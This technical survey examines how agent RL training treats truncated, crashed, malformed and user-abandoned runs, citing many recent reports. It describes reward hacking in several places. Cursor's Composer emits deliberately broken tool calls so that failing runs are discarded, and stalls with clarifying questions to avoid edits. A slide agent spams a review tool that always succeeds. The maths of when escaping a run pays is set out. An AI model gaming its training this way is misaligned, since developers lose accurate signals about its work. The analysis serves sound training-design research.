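- *Long-MDR* (2026), on research agents that work with images and text, penalises idling, looping and hitting the limit only when the run is unsuccessful. It also stops penalties from pushing a valid run's reward below zero, which limits the side effect shown in the table.
- *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026) discards very long failed runs, because it is hard to tell which step caused the failure and blaming all of them would distort the update.
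- *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) keeps long failures but normalises each run's contribution, so that a failure does not gain influence merely by containing more tokens.
- *LexiHorizon* (2026) restarts a search agent from the original question when its output reaches a set length without an answer, up to a maximum number of times.

A restart gives the agent another chance within the same run, but it discards whatever the agent had worked out before.

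### Pausing long runs instead of ending them

Many time limits exist only to stop slow runs from holding up the rest. In synchronous training, the model updates only after every run in the batch has finished. *Seer* (2025), which presents a system for speeding up this kind of training, reports that the last few long responses can take nearly half the total generation time.

*APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids waiting for slow answers by using partial rollouts. It requests 512 answers when it needs 256. Once 256 are complete, it pauses and stores the rest, then resumes them first in the next round, so they still reach training, but later.

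Zhou and colleagues compared training with pausing to ordinary synchronous training in 12 combinations of model, algorithm and mathematics dataset. With pausing, generation was 22.5% faster on average and final accuracy was 2.1 percentage points higher. Most of the accuracy improvement came from two combinations, with gains of 8.2 and 12.8 points; the other ten averaged only 0.4 points. The safest conclusion is that pausing saved time without reducing accuracy. They also saw answer lengths rise sharply late in several of the ordinary training runs, which lowered their scores, but never in the runs with pausing.

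The drawback of pausing is that the model changes while an answer is waiting. About 40% of the tokens in the following steps came from earlier versions of the model, although the training method assumes that the current version produced them. No answer in these experiments took more than five versions to finish, so the effect of longer delays is unknown.

Pausing also works for agents. In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025), the main process stops once it has completed 95% of the tasks in a batch. A separate process finishes the rest, and those results go into the next update. The setup allowed a delay of up to five updates and showed no loss of performance compared with using only fresh runs.

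None of this helps with a hard limit on context length or turns. An agent that has used all 200 of its turns has nothing to resume, and its run remains censored.

### Short runs arrive first

Asynchronous training removes the waiting. The agent keeps starting new runs, and the model updates whenever enough have finished. According to *Seer*, many practitioners still prefer synchronous training for its stability. One drawback of asynchronous training is a bias towards short runs at the start.

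Suppose a system always has 1,000 runs in progress, and half of the tasks take one hour and half take ten. About 1,000 runs finish in the first nine hours, all of them short, even though half of the runs started were long. Long runs then begin to finish, and the mix of finished runs eventually matches the mix of started ones if the system discards none. But by then the model may have had many updates based only on short runs. *AgentCPM-Explore* warns that very short successes can reach the update sooner and cause the model to overfit to simple patterns.

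*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its model of that name, gives two remedies. The system can limit how many runs from each dataset are in progress at once, which keeps a dataset of quick tasks from dominating. It can also discard short runs that return early until the mix of lengths settles. Although the second remedy also discards runs, it offsets the head start of short runs by making them less likely to be kept.

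The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company Upstage, describes a way to make fuller use of the runs. Before the first update, the agent generates several batches' worth of runs, which gives the long ones time to finish. The system then sorts the waiting runs by length, divides them into bins and draws one from each, so every batch covers the full range of lengths. This is meant to keep the model from learning a false link between length and reward.

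Asynchronous training can also lose long runs, because the model may be updated many times before they finish. A rule that drops any run containing tokens from outdated versions of the model would keep removing long runs throughout training. Upstage's system records which version produced each token. It accepts a run if a large enough share of its tokens is recent, and masks only the outdated tokens at the beginning.

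This keeps the later part of a long run for training but still drops the opening, where the agent explores the problem and chooses an approach. That could matter, since Zhao and colleagues found that in half of the failed runs they studied, the decisive error had occurred by step 7. Neither report measures how much its remedy helps.

### Are long runs worth keeping?

This effort is worthwhile only if long runs contain useful information. *Recursive AI-Led Development of Frontier Industrial Coding Model* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that they often don't. An AI agent did most of the development of iCoder, a model that writes chip designs and code for graphics processors. Across tens of thousands of attempts, the mean reward fell from about 0.27 for the shortest to 0.03 for those of medium length and 0.02 for those near the length limit. None of the longest attempts earned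 the full reward, and they tended to repeat fragments of reasoning or code. Allowing longer responses added no useful training signal.

In the same project, a limit on the length of the task description silently removed more than two-thirds of one validation set, so the reported score covered only the tasks with the shortest descriptions. Raising the limit restored the missing tasks.

The decline in reward is measured across all tasks together, so it does not prove that length itself is a bad sign. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs at an easy task, each taking 20 steps, and succeeds in 90 of them. It also makes 100 runs at a hard task, each taking 60 steps, and succeeds in 20. Successful runs then average 27 steps and failed ones 56, even though length is unrelated to success within either task. A developer who responded with a 50-step limit would lose every run at the hard task, including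 the 20 successes.

Real coding agents show a similar pattern. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs were between 12.6% and 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and the benchmark, and suggested stopping runs early when they are likely to fail. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) examined 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Failed runs were again longer for every agent, by 14% to 112%, but every agent also took more steps on harder tasks.

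To remove the effect of task difficulty, Mehtiyev and Assunção compared runs on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't. The pattern reversed, with successful runs averaging 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6. Successful runs were longer on 263 of the tasks. Agents that read more before editing and spent more of their steps on testing also tended to solve more tasks.

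This is good evidence against treating length as a sign of failure, but weaker evidence that longer runs do better. Each agent attempted each task only once, so comparing runs of the same task means comparing different agents, and stronger agents may both take more steps and succeed more often. To settle the question, one agent would have to attempt each task many times, with a limit high enough that few runs reach it.

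The best limit also depends on the model. In 2025, Together AI found that letting its agent use more than 32,000 tokens of context improved its score by at most about 2%. A year later, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reported that raising the maximum to one million tokens still improved results on very long tasks. A limit that mostly removes runs one model would have failed anyway may remove runs in which a better model would have succeeded.

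## Should a crashed or malformed run be dropped or scored as a failure?

When a crash ends a run before the verifier can check the work, the developers have to decide whether to drop the run or score it as a failure. Suppose a run crashes because the machine hosting its sandbox runs out of disk space. If other runs filled the disk, scoring this one as a failure punishes actions that had nothing to do with the crash. If the agent filled the disk itself by writing to a log file in an endless loop, dropping the run means that training doesn't discourage the loop. The record may look much the same in both cases, with a series of commands followed by an error.

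### The cost of blaming the agent

Sandbox faults can be common. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding agent from the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes problems that began with the previous version. Training often crashed, and even more often the reward rose only slowly. The developers blamed the learning algorithm and put considerable effort into tuning it. They then audited a sample of early runs and found that roughly 16% contained at least one failure of the sandbox rather than the model. If such faults occurred at random, about three-quarters of groups of eight runs would contain at least one affected run.

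Two faults each affected 6–7% of the data. The sandbox machines' disks were about 95% full at peak times, which slowed the sandboxes so much that runs timed out. Some system settings also overrode the verifier's own, so it gave wrong results and in effect flipped the reward. Repairs brought each fault below 1% and the overall error rate below 2%, and training collapses became about ten times rarer. The developers repaired many things at once, so the effect of each repair is unknown.

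A discard rule could have caught the timeouts but not the flipped rewards, because a wrong verdict looks the same as a correct one. Suppose two of eight runs fix a bug, but a fault records one of those passes as a zero. The score of that correct run falls from +1.73 to −0.38, so training discourages the actions that fixed the bug. If the developers knew about the fault and dropped the run, training would just ignore that run.

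Some faults do more harm than their frequency suggests. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) describes a small agent trained in several versions of a synthetic web environment, each with a different kind of defect. The most common defects often did only modest harm because the agent could still make progress, while rarer defects that made a task impossible each produced many misleading failures.

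That agent's training method did not compare attempts at the same task. In group-based training, which does, a task that always fails has no effect because every run scores zero, but a fault that hits only some of the runs does damage.

However, a fault does not always make a run useless. Kuaishou adds command failures, truncated outputs and noisy logs to its training environments so that the agent learns to keep working through them. This makes sense as long as the agent can see the problem and respond to it, and the verifier still works.

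### Composer's broken tool calls

Dropping runs can also cause problems, even when it looks like harmless cleaning. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, gives a clear example. Cursor makes an AI code editor and trains its coding model, Composer, partly on how real users react to it. Composer has to call tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor originally discarded every example with an invalid tool call.

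Cursor discarded training examples with broken tool calls, so Composer learned to emit one when it was likely to fail at a task and thereby avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by including broken tool calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, but they give no figures for how often Composer made them.

Dropping malformed runs can hide the damage that this rule causes. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 easy tasks and solves 90%, and attempts 1,000 hard tasks and solves 20%, for an overall success rate of 55%. If it then learns to make malformed tool calls on half of the hard tasks, it solves 100 fewer tasks, but its success rate among the kept runs rises to 67%.

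Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty by writing no code. Because of a quirk in the reward function, this incentive never reversed, and the editing rate would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the function.

In this second case, the reward function itself made inaction the safe choice, without any discard rule. The remedy also had to be more careful. Cursor could penalise every broken tool call because such calls are almost never useful, but it couldn't penalise every clarifying question because asking one is sometimes the right response to an ambiguous request.

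*Learning to Present* (2026) describes a similar failure in an agent that makes slides. The agent's more productive tools could fail and earn negative rewards, but its tool for reviewing slides always reported success. The agent began calling the review tool repeatedly. Its average reward rose from about −1 towards 0, which looked like progress, but the best rewards came from reviews that changed nothing.

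### When does a dropped run pay?

Suppose an attempt earns +1 if it passes and −1 if it fails, and let p be the chance that it passes. The expected reward is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

A dropped run has no effect on the model, which is equivalent to a reward of 0. If success scores +1 and failure −1, an attempt that succeeds with probability p has an expected reward of 2p − 1, so the agent does better by getting dropped whenever p is below one half. On a task it solves 20% of the time, an attempt averages −0.6, and a broken tool call that gets the run dropped raises that to 0.

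Training makes failed attempts less likely, and because the probabilities of all the agent's options must add up to one, broken calls become more likely even though training never rewards them directly. The model doesn't need to plan this or understand the discard rule.

The habit starts slowly and then speeds up. In the simplest case, the agent can only try the task or emit a broken call, which it does with probability b. The average push that training gives to the log-odds of a broken call is then

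b × (1 − b) × (1 − 2p)

With p at 20%, the push is about 0.006 when 1% of calls are broken and 0.15 when half are. An agent can learn to emit broken calls this way if it already emits one occasionally by accident, but not if it never does.

The threshold of one half depends on the rewards. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns −c, being dropped gives a higher expected reward when the chance of passing, p, is below c/(1 + c). A penalty of 0.2 puts the threshold at about 17%, and with no penalty, being dropped is never better than trying. Cursor's fix is to give broken calls −1 as well, so any attempt with some chance of passing has a higher expected reward than a broken call.

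The same reasoning applies to masked timeouts, since an agent whose run is going badly can avoid a negative reward by using up its remaining time.

### Rewards measured against a group average

Group-based training compares each run's reward with the average for its group, which changes the threshold. Let m be the average reward of the runs that remain in the group, σ their standard deviation, and q the chance that a particular run will pass from the point it has reached. With rewards of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, carrying on is worth about

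(q − m) / σ

and getting dropped is still worth 0. A dropped run therefore pays whenever q is below m. This is true even though failures carry no penalty, because subtracting the average gives every failure a negative score.

A difficult task no longer gives the agent a reason to escape at the outset. Before the agent has done anything, its chance of passing is the average for that task, so q equals m. In the earlier example with three of eight runs masked, the scores of the two passes (+1.22 each) and the three wrong answers (−0.82 each) add up to zero, so overall, training doesn't favor trying over getting dropped, or the reverse.

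The incentive returns once the agent can tell that a run is going worse than usual. Suppose it normally passes 40% of the time but has just deleted a file it needed, which cuts its chance of passing to 10%. On average, it would do better to break its next tool call on purpose than to continue, so an agent trained this way could learn to abort runs that go wrong.

Composer's behaviour is consistent with a reward measured from zero or from an average over many different tasks. In both cases, a hard task can fall below the threshold from the start. A real user's request usually happens only once, so there may be no other attempts to compare it with.

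### What should a malformed tool call cost?

Several projects now penalise malformed calls. In *SynPlanResearch-R1*, Zeng and colleagues at first returned the error message to the agent and let it continue. With a small model of about 4 billion parameters, the agent often began making so many malformed calls after about 40 updates that training crashed. They now end the run at the first malformed call and treat it as a format violation. This remedy is similar to Cursor's, but the cause was different because they had not been discarding these runs.

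Kuaishou penalises tool calls with missing or incorrect parameters, and calls that appear inside the model's reasoning, even if the run succeeds. *PGPO* (2026) describes a training method for agents that also penalises actions the software cannot parse or the environment rejects. In ALFWorld, 0.33% of actions were invalid over the whole of training, compared with 0.04% in the last 30 updates. In WebShop, the rate was 1.69% overall and 0.13% at the end. The penalty probably contributed to the decline, though an agent might also make fewer such errors because it gets better at the tasks.

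Penalising a malformed call is fair only if the agent wrote it incorrectly. *ClawGym II* describes software that tries to parse a tool call while the model is still writing it, and occasionally cuts off a correct call because of its own parsing error. The project avoids this by parsing the whole output once, after the model has finished its turn.

*ClawGym II* is more lenient when the agent is at fault. OpenClaw, one of its two harnesses, prompts the model to try again after a malformed tool call, and the training data leaves out the rejected attempt. The agent can't avoid a task this way, because the run continues and receives a score, but the malformed call itself is not penalized.

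A separate rule in the same system discards the whole run if it splits into too many branches, which usually means the agent is stuck in repeated or failed generation. The agent could exploit this rule to escape a run that is going badly. Training stayed stable for 200 to 400 updates, so any exploitation was not enough to destabilize it. *VeriGraph* creates a similar opportunity by masking runs with no successful tool call.

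### Who caused the crash?

To treat crashes differently according to their cause, a training system must record how each run ended. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training language models, labels how each run ended so that the training software can distinguish a completed task from an exhausted budget, a full context or an execution failure. However, the label "execution failure" does not identify the cause of the failure.

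*ClawGym II* decides which runs to drop by their symptoms. It excludes runs with explicit sandbox failures, such as HTTP errors or a failed start-up, from both the group average and the update. The agent cannot have caused a failed start-up. An HTTP error halfway through a run is more ambiguous, because an agent could cause one by killing the process that handles its requests.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a rule that depends on what caused the crash. DeepSeek often saw agents accidentally crash their environments, for instance by deleting critical programs or even the whole file system. When an agent crashes its environment, DeepSeek counts the run as a failure and sends a "repercussion" signal to the training software. It also restricts what agents can do inside the sandbox and confines each container's memory and processor use to one part of the machine. This should reduce the crashes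 that one run causes in another, which would make the remaining crashes easier to attribute.

Yang and colleagues use a fixed list of infrastructure errors to decide which failed runs to retry when training iCoder, their model for chip designs and graphics-processor code. Any failure not on the list counts against the model. If the retry still produces no verdict, the run receives a reward of −1 only to mark it as having no result, and the training software excludes it from the average, the standard deviation and the update.

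Yang and colleagues rejected scoring these runs as zero because that would penalise whole families of tasks whenever their testing software was unreliable. In one case, a test program tried to open a missing file before it reached the model's design. They also rejected using −1 as an ordinary reward, which would be worse because it would punish the run for a fault it did not cause.

Filling in missing results with the group average makes the rewards look less varied than they are, so training reacts more strongly to the other runs. In the group with two passes, three wrong answers and three missing results, the passes would score +1.55 and the wrong answers −1.03, instead of the +1.22 and −0.82 they would score if the missing results were dropped.

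This system's best feature is that only a trusted control channel can mark a run as unverified, so the model cannot get a run dropped by printing something that looks like a server error. The system also halts if too many runs go without a verdict, which would expose a sudden rise in dropped runs. But iCoder's task is comparatively easy to secure, because the model submits finished code that the verifier can run in isolation. An agent that works for dozens of turns inside its environment has many more ways to interfere with it.

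### Dropping only the server's own faults

*Explore More, Drift Less* addresses that harder case in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps in which the agent completes tasks by writing and running Python. The training system drops a run only if the server classifies the error as a server fault. If the agent writes an infinite loop, the run scores 0 like any other failure. A run that runs out of memory also scores 0 if it used up the memory itself, but the system drops it if another run used up the memory and caused the server's process to die.

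The system drops these runs before it calculates any scores, so the group becomes smaller. If it calculated scores first, the dropped runs would count as failures in the average even if the update ignored them. With two passes, three wrong answers and three server crashes, the passes would each score +1.73 and the wrong answers −0.58. The five surviving runs' scores would add up to more than zero, so training would encourage the agent's behaviour in those runs partly because the server had crashed in the others.

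If the agent had caused those crashes, however, that extra encouragement would be useful, because it would favour runs that did not crash. Dropping the crashed runs first is correct for genuine server faults, but it removes that encouragement when the server mislabels a crash caused by the agent as a server fault.

The paper's coding experiments use a blunter rule. A crash, a timeout, a missing patch or a patch that cannot be applied receives a penalty of 0.2, while a patch that fails the tests scores 0. This removes the incentive to crash, since even a wrong patch scores higher. But if the system records a server fault as the agent's crash, the agent receives a lower score than it would for a wrong patch.

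The developers attach three caveats to the AppWorld rule. The most basic is that it relies on a rule of thumb to decide whether the agent or the server caused a fault. Attributing an agent's fault to the server removes the run and makes the agent's results look better than they should. Attributing a server fault to the agent counts the run as a failure, which is the more cautious error. The first error seems more dangerous in the long run, because the agent can learn to cause more of those faults but cannot learn to prevent random server failures.

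The developers did not record how many runs they dropped, so they cannot report an exclusion rate or show how much the rule affected the result. They suggest retraining with every dropped run scored as a failure, which would put an upper limit on the selection effect, but they have not done so. Their logs show that no run ended because text generation was aborted, but this does not rule out server faults.

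Before the developers built the more reliable server, similar training runs levelled off at about 47% of tasks completed because faults were silently corrupting the environment. Afterwards, comparable training setups reached 73–74%. That gain of roughly 26 points exceeds the effect of any change they tested to the training method. For example, cutting the number of attempts per task from 32 to 8 lowered the score by 16.4 points.

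However, the new server also limited each process's memory, replaced unhealthy processes and kept runs from interfering with one another, so the developers cannot separate the benefit of removing false failures from the benefit of losing fewer runs. Kuaishou's improvement also came from repairing its sandboxes. Both cases are good evidence that reliable infrastructure matters, but neither shows how much a discard rule helps once the infrastructure works.

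## What does a session that the user abandons tell us?

When a user closes a session or stops replying, the record often ends after the agent's last action, without the error message that a crash leaves. It can look the same whether the user lost patience, got the answer they wanted, decided to build something else, or finished the agent's partial fix by hand.

### Good abandonment

Search engine developers faced this problem long before agent developers did. They generally took a click on a result as a sign that a search had worked, and no click as a sign that it had failed. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, argued against treating every abandoned search as a failure. They used the term "good abandonment" for cases where the results page met the user's need without a click or another search. For example, someone who searches for an exchange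 rate can read it on the results page.

Li and colleagues at Google sampled searches that users had not followed with a click or another search within 24 hours. They judged that an ideal results page could have answered 19% of these abandoned searches on PCs in Japan, 23% in China and 32% in the United States. On phones, the range was 32% to 55%. They also judged that the pages Google had returned clearly or possibly answered 56% of the answerable searches on PCs and 70% on phones. These judgments were informed guesses, because search logs don't record what the user wanted or whether they got it.

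### One hundred sessions, forty of them abandoned

Suppose a coding agent has 100 sessions: 30 questions about existing code, 40 small edits and 30 large changes. Users abandon 15 of the questions, 5 of the small edits and 20 of the large changes. Of these 40 sessions, 15 are good abandonments, though the developers don't know this. In 10 of them the user got an answer, and in 5 the user finished a large change themselves from a useful draft. The other 60 sessions have a clear result, and 45 succeed.

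The agent therefore helped in 60 of the 100 sessions. The table shows what the developers would measure and which successes they could use for fine-tuning. The classifier is a model that reads each abandoned session and correctly identifies 80% of the good abandonments and 80% of the bad ones.

| Treatment of abandoned sessions | Measured success rate | Questions kept | Small edits kept | Large changes kept |
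|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 75% | 14 | 28 | 3 |
| Count as failures | 45% | 14 | 28 | 3 |
| Sort with the classifier | 62% | 23 | 29 | 10 |
| Perfect knowledge | 60% | 24 | 28 | 8 |

Dropping the abandoned sessions makes the agent look much better than it is, and counting them as failures makes it look much worse. For fine-tuning on successes, both rules produce the same data. Small edits make up 62% of that data but only 47% of the true successes. The selection formula for success filtering still applies, but a session must now both succeed and leave evidence that it did. This filter removes large changes, as expected, but also some easy questions that the agent answered so well that the user had nothing to add.

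In reinforcement learning, counting abandonment as failure discourages what the agent did in the 15 sessions where it helped, and could teach it to keep users talking. Dropping abandoned sessions lets the agent avoid a penalty, as Composer did with broken tool calls, because a vague answer that makes the user give up is penalized less than a visible failure.

The classifier's 62% is close to the truth partly because its errors nearly cancel out. It misses 3 good abandonments and accepts 5 bad ones, 3 of which are large changes. As a result, 3 of the 10 large changes in the training data would be false passes.

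An accuracy of 80% may also be optimistic. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trained models to predict whether code written by OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, would survive into the final version of a change. Given one piece of work that survived and one that didn't, their best model ranked the surviving one higher 69% of the time. A model trained only on benchmark runs, with test results as labels, did so 45% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A classifier trained on unit-test results may therefore be useless for sorting abandoned sessions.

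### Why do people stop a coding agent?

Some evidence on users' reasons comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by their apparent cause:

- The user supplied missing technical context or a correction (32%).
- Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%).
- The user had received enough help to continue alone (7%).
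- The user wanted to take the next step personally, such as testing or deploying the code (7%).
- The user changed the requirements (5%).

At least 19% of the interruptions therefore had a cause other than poor work by the agent. Even the largest category is mixed, since the user may have left out the missing context. These figures are only a rough guide to abandonment, because many people who interrupt an agent then continue the session.

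Experienced users interrupted Claude more often than new users did, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5%. Anthropic attributes the difference to a change in how people supervise the agent, from approving each action to letting it run and stepping in when necessary. A rule that discarded interrupted runs would therefore remove a larger share of experienced users' work.

Novices are more likely to give up when a session runs into trouble. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Among those that hit a problem, such as a failed test or a frustrated user, 19% were abandoned when the user seemed to be a novice at the task, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. The study counts a session as abandoned only if a model judges it a failure and the agent wrote no code. This excludes good abandonment, but it also excludes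 users who gave up after the agent had written some code.

Requiring proof of success would also remove a larger share of novices' sessions. Only 15% of their sessions succeeded and left hard evidence of it, such as a commit (a saved change to the code) or a passing test, compared with 28–33% for users of intermediate skill or above. Training data limited to proven successes would therefore contain relatively few requests from people who don't know exactly what to ask for.

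### Sessions that leave no record

Some abandoned sessions never reach a dataset. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish them. The logging tool stores each session alongside a commit, so the dataset leaves out sessions where the user abandoned the agent's output entirely.

A judge model gave the captured sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if abandoned sessions made up 10% of all sessions and each scored zero, the average would be 65.9. At 30%, it would be 51.2. The actual share is unknown, and a score of zero is the worst case. If 30% were missing but half of those had gone as well as the captured sessions and the rest scored zero, the average would be about 62.

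Even when a user complains, the log often doesn't show whether the problem was solved. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions, including some from an earlier release of SWE-chat. It found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, but the logs showed a resolution in only 9.33% of them. In the rest, the developer may have fixed the problem by hand, put up with it or given up. The method also could not count developers who rejected the agent's work without saying so.

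Users also seem to stay silent about failures often in ordinary chat. In Potts and Sudhof (2026), *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, a model labelled 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It classed about 63% as failures, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The most common pattern was "the walkaway", an abrupt and unexplained end. However, most of the conversations contained only one user message, so those users never had a chance to complain within the chat. In longer conversations, the share of failures with no overt sign of a problem fell to 50%.

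### Turning reactions into rewards

Cursor trains Composer on the reactions that users do leave. According to Jackson and colleagues, the editor records how people respond to the model, and Cursor condenses billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. It then updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, so the data comes from the current version of the model or one very close to it.

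Jackson and colleagues don't list everything that goes into the reward, but they report two measures of user reaction from a live comparison of model versions. Composer's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often after the training, and users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often.

Whether the user keeps the agent's edit can separate some good abandonments from bad ones. A kept edit counts in the agent's favour even if the user left without comment, and a deleted edit counts against it. This measure could miss cases where the user rewrites the agent's idea in their own way, though these seem uncommon. When Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions of agent-written code, 92 had not reappeared in the commit in any form. A bigger problem is that many sessions have no edit to track. In 25% of the SWE-chat sessions, people wrote all the committed code themselves and used the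 agent for things like explaining code or debugging.

A lack of dissatisfied follow-ups is weaker evidence of success than it seems, because a user who gives up and leaves doesn't send one either. An agent could score better on this measure by driving away its unhappiest users.

Most interactions with Composer are short, so feedback arrives within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours as tasks get longer, which would make feedback less frequent but clearer, because the user would be judging a finished result. But a long silence would be harder to interpret, since the user might have abandoned the work or not looked at it yet. If training went ahead without waiting for a reaction, that session would be censored, and dropping it would favour short tasks.

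Other systems use a fixed rule to label silence. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes training a model that suggests code as the user types. If the user doesn't accept a suggestion within 10 seconds, the system records a rejection. *TRACE* (2026), which looks for the causes of user dissatisfaction with agents, gives a session's abrupt end the same weight as a thumbs-down. These simple rules count every good abandonment as a failure.

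*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains a model on what the user writes next, such as a complaint that it ignored an instruction. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) also learns from users' replies and corrections, along with other signals such as tool output. If a user leaves without replying, the training data doesn't include their opinion of the agent's final answer.

### Pull requests that nobody merges

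Public code repositories provide better data on unused work. An agent can submit its work as a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers may merge or close. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,596 pull requests from five agents. Maintainers merged 71% of them. The researchers examined 600 of the unmerged ones by hand. In 38% of these, no person meaningfully engaged with the work before it was closed. Another 23% duplicated other pull requests, 17% failed automated checks and about 6% contained incorrect or incomplete code.

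In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) excluded pull requests without human comments. Of the 353 rejections they examined, 35.7% were clearly the agent's fault, and 31.2% had other causes, such as a duplicate or a change that newer work had replaced. The remaining 33.1% had no discernible reason, so the agent could have been at fault in anywhere from 36% to 69% of the rejections.

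Separating these causes can change how agents compare. In the data from Peralta and colleagues, maintainers rejected 46% of pull requests from the agent Devin and 29% of those from OpenAI's Codex. But only 24% of the sampled Devin rejections were clearly the agent's fault, compared with 48% for Codex. Multiplying the two rates gives clear agent failures in about 11% of Devin's pull requests and 14% of Codex's. If every unexplained rejection is also counted as the agent's fault, the figures are 25% and 24%. The samples are small, but the 17-point gap in rejection rates disappears either way. A training system that counted every rejection as a failure would penalise Devin partly for the projects it worked on.

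The share of rejections left unexplained varies widely between studies. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found no explanation for 64.1% of them. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), which covers only bug fixes, found no explanation for 4.0% and attributed another 4.6% to a lack of reviewer engagement. The samples differ, and the effort put into finding a reason may differ too. The study of bug fixes traced linked issues and in some cases found that another merged change had already solved the problem. Developers may be able to recover some missing results the same way, by looking beyond the agent's own record.

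The contributor's side can also abandon a pull request, though this seems rare. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports "ghosting" in 3.8% of rejected pull requests that had received human feedback. The strongest predictor of ghosting was a large change across many files without a plan.

Training only on merged work would shift the mix of tasks slightly. In the data from Ehsani and colleagues, maintainers merged 84% of documentation changes but only 64% of bug fixes. Documentation would therefore rise from about 12% of the pull requests to 14%, while bug fixes would fall from 24% to 22%. Some merges also depended on a reviewer's help. Peralta and colleagues found that 15.4% of merged pull requests had needed it, and in half of those cases the reviewer had added code directly.

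### Does dropping abandoned sessions change the model?

No study appears to have measured how dropping abandoned sessions affects a trained model. Wang and colleagues came closest when they fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter coding model on 3,673 pieces of real work whose code had survived in full, and separately on the same number chosen at random. The model solved 46.6% of SWE-bench Verified before this training, 46.2% after training on the random selection, and 50.4% after training on the surviving code.

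This supports choosing work that users kept, but it doesn't isolate the effect of abandonment. Only 4% of the work in the full dataset had a survival label, so the random selection could include good answers that involved no code as well as drafts that users had abandoned. Each piece of work also ended, by definition, with the agent declaring that it had finished, which excludes work that a user cut short. And SWE-bench Verified consists of well-specified bugs with no user involved, so it would not measure whether the model had become worse at answering questions or handling vague requests.

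## Does dropping failures leave agents without practice at recovery?

After a mistake, an agent may face a situation that was rare in its training runs. To recover, it must notice that the run has gone wrong and return to a state from which it can complete the task. Success filtering keeps the runs in which recovery worked and removes those in which it failed. Whether this leaves the agent with too little practice depends on how often the original runs included a recovery and on the agent's other training.

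### How one mistake leads to more

The problem is older than language-model agents. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) considers a learner that imitates an expert for T steps and errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits. A mistake can take the learner to a state the expert never visited, where it has no example to follow and may well err again. The expected number of mistakes can therefore grow in proportion to T²ε instead of Tε.

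Suppose a learner gets 1% of steps wrong while it is on the expert's path. If it returns to the path after every mistake, it averages half a mistake in a 50-step task and one mistake in a 100-step task. If it gets every step wrong after its first mistake, it averages about 11 mistakes in the 50-step task and 37 in the 100-step task.

Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner acts, the expert says what it would have done in each state the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the answers collected so far. Repeating this gives the learner examples of what to do in the situations its own mistakes create.

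The method depends on the expert being able to recover from the learner's mistakes. The learner does worse than the expert by at most about uTε, where u is the most that a single mistake can worsen the result if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small. If the learner has deleted the only copy of a file, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for plain imitation.

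This problem arises even if developers discard nothing, because a skilled expert rarely makes the learner's mistakes. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, found it in coding agents. They converted the runs of a weaker "student" model and a stronger expert into numerical representations, and the representations grew further apart as the runs went on.

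### What the filter keeps

Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 40% of 1,000 runs. It recovers from the error in a fifth of those runs and succeeds in 90% of the others.

| Type of run | All runs | Kept runs |
|---|---|---|
| No serious error | 600 | 540 |
| Serious error, repaired | 80 | 80 |
| Serious error, not repaired | 320 | 0 |

Serious errors occur in 40% of all runs but in only 13% of the kept runs. The agent repaired every serious error in the kept runs, compared with only one in five across all runs.

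The filter keeps all 80 successful recoveries. Imitating the unfiltered runs would probably be worse, because four out of five examples of what to do after a serious error would be bad. The filter does remove 320 situations in which the agent needed a good next action and didn't find one, but just keeping those runs would not supply that action, so a person or another model has to demonstrate it.

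The 80 recoveries probably also involve the errors easiest to repair. In the Terminal-Bench runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated, successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, while failed attempts took 12.

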